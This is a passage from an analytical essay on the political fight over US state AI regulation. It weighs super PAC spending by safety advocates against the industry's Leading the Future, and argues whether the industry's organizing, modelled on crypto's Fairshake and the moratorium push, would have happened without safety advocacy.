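The advocates also gained money and attention, partly because of the attacks on them. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counted $44.4 million in spending by super PACs that favored safety rules or were populist critics of AI, and $27.9 million by the industry's side. The gap may be smaller, since Citation Needed put Leading the Future's spending alone at $37.6 million. Even by that higher figure, the advocates' side spent more than Leading the Future, which had set out to intimidate it.

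Hashim and Irwin reported that Leading the Future also received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and that an aide to the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted his gift. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First called the election results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Public First had an interest in saying so, and Democrats won almost everywhere that year, but the claim would have sounded absurd when Leading the Future launched.

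A critic who blames the advocates for provoking the super PAC should also credit them with some of the backlash against it. On the evidence up to December 2026, the advocates seem to have gained more than they lost, though how much more depends on how valuable the new laws are. Someone who thinks publishing a safety framework prevents few disasters will conclude that the advocates gained little and lost a lot.

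The evidence is mixed on whether a gentler approach could have achieved the same gains with less opposition. Trade associations softened their opposition when the bills got weaker. OpenAI, however, sent its subpoenas while Encode was working on SB 53, a bill that legislators called very light-touch. Calvin told Goldman that he had delayed his public complaint until Newsom signed the bill because he didn't want the story to become a fight between Encode and OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz objects in principle to state rules on AI development, so a milder bill was unlikely to satisfy it.

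### Critics of the movement's tactics

Some of the most useful criticism comes from people who share the advocates' aims or at least take them seriously. Kohler and Klaus thought the careless first draft of SB 1047 had made the bill a target, which was avoidable. Revising the draft also drew criticism from Casado, who complained that the bill was badly written and changing "almost daily."

Other people who worry about AI risk blamed the way advocates talked about it. By 2024, some complained that campaigners for a pause in AI development had taken their arguments to the public without first testing them on informed skeptics. Vague warnings did reduce the movement's support in Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had once called himself "freaked out" by the most advanced models, said that year that he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to prevent.

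The investor Gavin Baker made a broader accusation on a podcast in August 2026, saying that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and contributed to the opposition to data centers. Amodei replied that the real cause was "a crisis of trust," and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they hadn't yet delivered the benefits they had promised. He has an obvious interest in that answer, but people have plenty of reasons to oppose a data center near their homes that have nothing to do with his warnings.

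Leicht criticized both sides' decision to fight through super PACs. He estimated that the two networks together had about $150 million, which they could have used to teach policymakers about AI's benefits and risks. He expected them to waste much of it canceling each other out. But he called the safety side's super PAC a "prudent reaction" to the danger of being outspent, so he blamed the situation more than the advocates.

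Some people at OpenAI thought the company had handled its critics badly. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote of SB 53 that there were "so many ways to engage productively," and warned colleagues against becoming "a frightening power." OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that groups advocating on AI should be honest about whom they represent and avoid astroturfing (faking grassroots support). If OpenAI had better ways to respond to its critics, they can't be entirely to blame for how it responded.

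Leicht also doubted that public anger at AI would help safety advocates as much as they hoped. He argued that the laws that matter most for frontier safety are narrow and technical, while the anti-AI laws that appeal to voters are much broader, and that advocates have less influence over their allies' demands as the issue becomes more popular. The 2026 elections gave his argument some support. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cited, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combined the two, and opposing data centers doesn't lead to safety testing of AI models.

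## The argument that the response would have come anyway

Many voters who oppose data centers came to that view without help from safety advocates, and AI companies might likewise have organized without provocation from them. A defender of the advocates can build that case on five premises:

1. Andreessen Horowitz had decided to fund elections, and crypto companies were showing how to do it, before SB 1047 became a threat.
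2. AI companies had become so valuable that even a small risk of regulation justified heavy political spending.
3. States were regulating AI for reasons that had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.
4. Other industries tried to override state or local laws without a comparable safety movement to provoke them.
5. The 2024 election gave the industry allies in Washington who were willing to override the states.

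Most of these premises are fairly well supported. Together they make it likely that the industry would have organized by the end of 2026 anyway, but they are much weaker evidence of whom it would have attacked.

### A firm already in politics

On December 14, 2023, Horowitz announced in *Politics and the Future* (2023) that his firm would support political candidates "for the first time." He described its partners as one-issue voters who would back anyone in favor of new technology and oppose anyone who wanted to "choke off" important technologies. Wiener introduced SB 1047 two months later, so the firm can't have entered elections because of that bill, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as the first state or national bill specifically about extreme risks from frontier models.

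The announcement came before SB 1047 but not before safety advocacy, so its date helps the advocates less than it seems to. Horowitz already objected to "regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D." FLOPs are arithmetic operations, which SB 1047 later used to set its threshold. Two months before the announcement, President Biden had signed an executive order that made developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ of them. Campaigners had also been calling for a pause in AI development since the spring, and by April Thierer (2023), in *On Pausing AI*, was recommending a debate against the idea. Safety advocacy may therefore have been one of the things that worried Horowitz.

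The industry's response may not have been much of a change. Tech Policy Press' *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism* questioned what was new about it, since Marc Andreessen had been giving money to politicians for years. If the founders would have kept giving anyway, safety advocates can only have changed what the money was for.

### The example of Fairshake

Andreessen Horowitz took its method, funding super PACs, from the crypto industry. Fairshake is a network of super PACs whose largest donors are the crypto exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm gave Fairshake another $25 million in May 2024.

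Fairshake and its affiliates spent roughly $130 million on the 2024 elections. The first big target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. Citation Needed's *Follow the Crypto 2024* (2024) put the spending against her at $10,044,813, more than half of what crypto super PACs spent in the state. The network reportedly expected her to become an ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a leading critic of crypto, though Porter wasn't a leading critic herself. She lost in the primary. In the fall, the network spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio, who also lost, and over $10 million supporting each of the Democrats who won Senate seats in Arizona and Michigan. Its preferred candidates lost only a few general election races.

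Porter finished third and might have lost even without the ads, but other politicians still noticed them. Fairshake had $64 million left over for the next cycle and raised another $129 million, according to White.

Leading the Future copied much of this, including the spokesman, the separate arms for each party and the ads about other subjects. The sums were also similar. Andreessen and Horowitz's first gifts to it totaled $25 million, and it threatened to spend up to $10 million against Bores, about what Fairshake had spent against Porter. Even without SB 1047, the firm would have had the money, the consultants and a recent success to imitate.

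But crypto companies organized after the exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022 and federal regulators began suing the industry. Fairshake is therefore evidence that the threat needn't come from people worried about human extinction, but not that rich industries do this without being threatened. Not everyone in crypto drew the same conclusion about AI, either. Ripple's co-founder, Chris Larsen, became one of Bores's biggest supporters.

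### The value at stake

AI companies had more to protect every few months. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion. In March 2025 it announced a round of up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, and that October its employees sold shares at a price that implied $500 billion. Lobbying grew too. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Andreessen Horowitz had been expanding its lobbying in Washington, and by 2025 the largest AI companies were spending tens of millions of dollars a year lobbying Congress.

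Political spending looks cheap next to what a strict law could cost an AI company. If a law reduced the value of a $500 billion company by 1%, the loss would be $5 billion. The $125 million that Leading the Future raised in 2025 would then pay for itself if it made the law 2.5 percentage points less likely.

This calculation wrongly assumes that the donors own the whole company. If they owned 5% of it, the law would cost them $250 million, and the same spending would be worthwhile only if it made the law at least 50 percentage points less likely. Most of the benefit would go to other shareholders, who could let someone else pay. A firm with stakes in many AI companies has more reason to give, which may be why Andreessen Horowitz did while many other rich investors gave little or nothing.

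A high valuation gives a company a reason to spend only if something threatens it, so the premise about money depends on the premise about state laws.

### State bills on other subjects

State legislatures produced far more AI bills each year, and very few of the resulting laws concerned catastrophic risk.

| Year | AI bills introduced | AI laws enacted | Catastrophic-risk laws |
|---|---|---|---|
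| 2024 | 634 | 99 | None; Newsom vetoed SB 1047 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 2 (California, New York) |
| 2026 | More than 1,500 | 109 by July 1 | 1 (Illinois, later in July) |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. The 2026 bill count comes from Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), and the law count from Brennen, who counts somewhat differently. He found 121 laws by the same date in 2025, so states were passing AI laws slightly more slowly in 2026 even though there were more bills.

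Catastrophic-risk laws made up 1.4% of the 2025 total, while deepfake laws made up 46%. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports figures from the National Conference of State Legislatures showing that bills aimed at private companies rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025. Companies would have faced hundreds of bills a year even if the safety movement had never existed.

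Most of those bills would have had little effect on AI developers. Adler (2025), in *Mythbusting the supposed "1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation"*, found that about 40% of the bills in the usual count weren't really about AI, and that about 90% of the rest put no specific requirements on developers. That would leave about 60 out of a thousand. Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, doubted that more than about 40 a year mattered for frontier development. The Institute for Family Studies (2026) counted only 26 laws from 2025 that directly regulated AI companies. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, also thought that only a few dozen of the thousand bills were substantive regulation, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

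Safety advocates have good reason to cite these figures against the patchwork argument, but they can't easily claim both that the other state bills were mostly harmless and that those bills were enough to make the industry organize. Safety bills made up a much larger share of the few dozen bills that mattered to frontier developers.

Opponents may have reacted to the total number of state AI bills whatever safety advocates did. *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) pointed out that states were introducing almost eight a day and urged Congress to override them. It is hard to tell whether the total alarmed opponents or just gave them a good argument for something they already wanted.

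Some of the other laws were severe. Engine says that a 2026 Tennessee law makes it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and lets people sue for $150,000. SB 1047 contained nothing as drastic for an ordinary chatbot company. The Tennessee law came too late to explain why Leading the Future started, but laws like it would have given its donors reason to continue.

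### Colorado's discrimination law

The best evidence for this premise comes from Colorado, where legislators passed a broad AI law in 2024 that addressed discrimination, not catastrophes. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, a home, health care or something similarly important. From February 2026, companies that developed or used such systems would have to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company would be presumed to have done so if it took certain steps. An employer using hiring software, for example, would have to assess the software's effects and review it every year. It would also have to tell applicants about the software, let them correct false data, and offer an appeal to a human where feasible.

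Industry opposition to Colorado's AI bill came quickly. On May 7, the day before the legislature's final votes, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Polis to veto it. The Chamber of Progress (2024) did the same three days later, and so did the Consumer Technology Association. Polis signed the bill "with reservations" on May 17 and asked the industry to help refine it before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

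About 200 technology executives and venture capitalists then protested to the state. One of them, the investor Dan Caruso, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that he had learned of the bill only after it became law. He worried that it would cover even a grocery store with AI in its checkout scanners. Within four weeks of the bill's signing, Polis, the attorney general and the bill's main Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said their changes would "completely neuter" what was already "a largely industry-crafted bill."

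Colorado legislators failed to agree on a revision of the state's AI law in their regular 2025 session. In a special session later that year, they could agree only to move the start date from February to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). In May 2026 they replaced the law with one based mostly on notice and disclosure. The industry had fought the original law for nearly two years before xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court.

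In Colorado, investors rallied against an AI law within weeks, without any involvement by the safety movement. They also made the same complaint about startups that opponents of SB 1047 made. But they lobbied to amend that one law, and Caruso hoped to help write the amendments. They did not create a permanent fund to defeat legislators.

Leading the Future left Colorado out of its first four states, even though the state's discrimination law had not been repealed. Legislators in three of the four (New York, California and Illinois) had introduced catastrophic-risk bills in 2025. This is weak evidence that safety bills mattered more to the network than Colorado's law did, because those three are also large states and Colorado was already backing away from its law.

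### Privacy and tobacco

Two older campaigns look a lot like the drive against state AI laws. California passed its Consumer Privacy Act in June 2018, after a real estate developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had gathered enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the ballot. Within months, technology companies and business groups were asking Congress for a national privacy law that would override California's. In the 1980s and 1990s, tobacco companies had similarly persuaded many state legislatures to bar cities from passing strict smoking rules.

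| | Privacy | Tobacco | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws the industry wanted to override | State privacy laws | Local smoking rules | State AI laws |
| Who would override them | Congress | State legislatures | Congress or the president |
| Who had pressed for the laws | Privacy groups and a wealthy donor | Local health campaigners | Safety groups, but also many others |
| Rules offered in exchange | A national privacy law | Usually a weaker statewide smoking law | None in the 2025 moratorium |
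| Election spending | No well-known fund against sponsors | Contributions to state legislators | Super PACs, one of which attacked a sponsor |

In all three cases, an industry that was losing in one set of legislatures complained about differing rules and asked a friendlier or slower legislature to take over. Even without a safety movement to fight, the AI industry would probably have made the same request once enough states had passed laws on hiring software and chatbots.

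Tobacco, however, is a poor example of an unprovoked industry. It faced one of the most effective public health movements in American history. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, said in the 1990s that the industry went to state legislatures because it couldn't beat the health campaigners locally. If anything, his account supports the claim that advocates provoke such a response. Privacy is a slightly better example, but Mactaggart's ballot measure was also advocacy, and California legislators passed their law largely to get him to withdraw it. Both cases show that the response doesn't require a movement like AI safety, with its particular donors and its warnings about extinction, but neither shows an industry seeking an override when nobody was campaigning against it.

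The moratorium also differs from the privacy example. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of earlier federal overrides found that Congress doesn't typically block state technology laws without replacing them, and that major preemption laws have usually had support from both parties. On privacy, companies wanted a federal law to replace the state ones. That history would therefore lead us to expect something like the Obernolte–Trahan draft much more than a ten-year ban with no federal replacement.

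### The opening in Washington

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, less than two weeks after publishing their essay on Little Tech. Horowitz said that "for Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," according to SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024). After Trump won the election, federal officials began to treat AI regulation as a threat to the country. Trump signed an order on American "AI dominance" in January 2025, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February that restricting AI would mean "paralyzing" a promising technology.

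Brett Guthrie, the new chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in March that the United States shouldn't "regulate like Europe or California regulates." California had no catastrophic-risk law then, but it had many other rules for technology companies. His committee proposed the moratorium two months later.

The moratorium probably depended on the election but not on SB 1047. Kamala Harris would have been very unlikely to sign a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Republicans who distrusted regulation in general could have complained about Colorado's law instead. The election explains the super PACs less well, because the industry would have had less need to frighten state legislators if the White House could block state laws by itself. McCune's account, that the firm donated because the moratorium was defeated, explains the timing better.

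### Where the idea of a moratorium came from

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, developed the idea of a moratorium a year before Congress took it up. Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium* credits him with proposing it first. The R Street Institute published the proposal on May 29, 2024, in *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, and Thierer (2024) presented it to Congress's Joint Economic Committee six days later.

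He took it from earlier technology policy. His main models were the 1998 ban on new internet access taxes and a 2004 law that kept federal regulators from imposing heavy rules on commercial human spaceflight. He also cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which stopped states from keeping companies out of the telephone business. All three reflect the belief that government should let a new industry grow before regulating it. That belief was common in Washington in the 1990s, long before anyone lobbied for AI safety.

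The precedents Thierer cited were narrower than his proposal. The tax law left states free to regulate the internet in other ways, and the space law restrained a federal agency, not the states. But his proposal was more balanced than the one Congress considered. It would have limited new federal rules as well as state ones, left existing laws in force, and made exceptions for areas such as education, insurance and policing.

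Recent events in Colorado and California also prompted Thierer. Colorado had enacted its law 12 days earlier, and Polis had used his signing statement to call for a federal law that would "limit and preempt" differing state rules. In California, SB 1047 was moving through the legislature. Thierer opened by contrasting his plan with the critics who wanted to pause AI development, and argued that the country needed to pause regulation instead, so he partly borrowed the form of his proposal from the people he was arguing against.

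By the following spring, Thierer was giving safety bills priority. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Thierer (2025) told a working group of Guthrie's committee that a moratorium should "at a minimum" stop states from regulating frontier models, as California's SB 1047 would have done. He warned that New York, Illinois and Massachusetts had similar bills. Discrimination laws like Colorado's were a secondary target, which he said Congress should also consider covering.

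Colorado's law alone would probably have led Thierer to propose some kind of federal override, since he had opposed state technology rules for years and Polis was asking for one. SB 1047 seems to have made the proposal more urgent and given it a clearer target. The committee then wrote a much broader ban, so his priorities had limited influence on the text.

### Dates, sums and targets

A skeptic can accept all five premises and still object that they predict only that the industry would respond somehow, at some point. Wealth and state regulation don't explain why the industry organized in 2025 instead of 2028, why it raised over $100 million, or why it attacked Alex Bores.

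Fairshake's example partly answers this objection, because it helps explain the date and size of Leading the Future's launch. Fairshake's success in November 2024 made the next election cycle the obvious time to copy it, and an AI network had to start in 2025 to influence the 2026 primaries. The amounts follow Fairshake's example too. This doesn't rule out safety bills as a cause, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act were both pending when Leading the Future launched.

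The choice of target is much harder to explain without safety advocacy. Fairshake's method requires an enemy whom other politicians will recognize, but it doesn't determine which one. Without catastrophic-risk bills, an AI super PAC might have attacked Rodriguez in Colorado or the sponsor of a strict chatbot law, but it would have had no RAISE Act to attack Bores over.

The comparison with privacy, tobacco and crypto is also weaker evidence than it seems, since those industries come to mind because they fought back. A fairer test would be to list every industry, including drones, short-term rentals and ride-hailing, that states or cities began to regulate over some period, and count how many sought an override. Many probably did. Uber and Lyft, for instance, got most states to pass ride-hailing laws, which often overrode city rules.

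Very few industries have probably built a $100 million fund to reward and punish politicians. Crypto and AI are the clear recent examples, and they aren't independent, because Andreessen Horowitz or its founders helped pay for both. The form of the AI industry's response may therefore reflect what one investment firm learned from crypto more than how industries generally behave.
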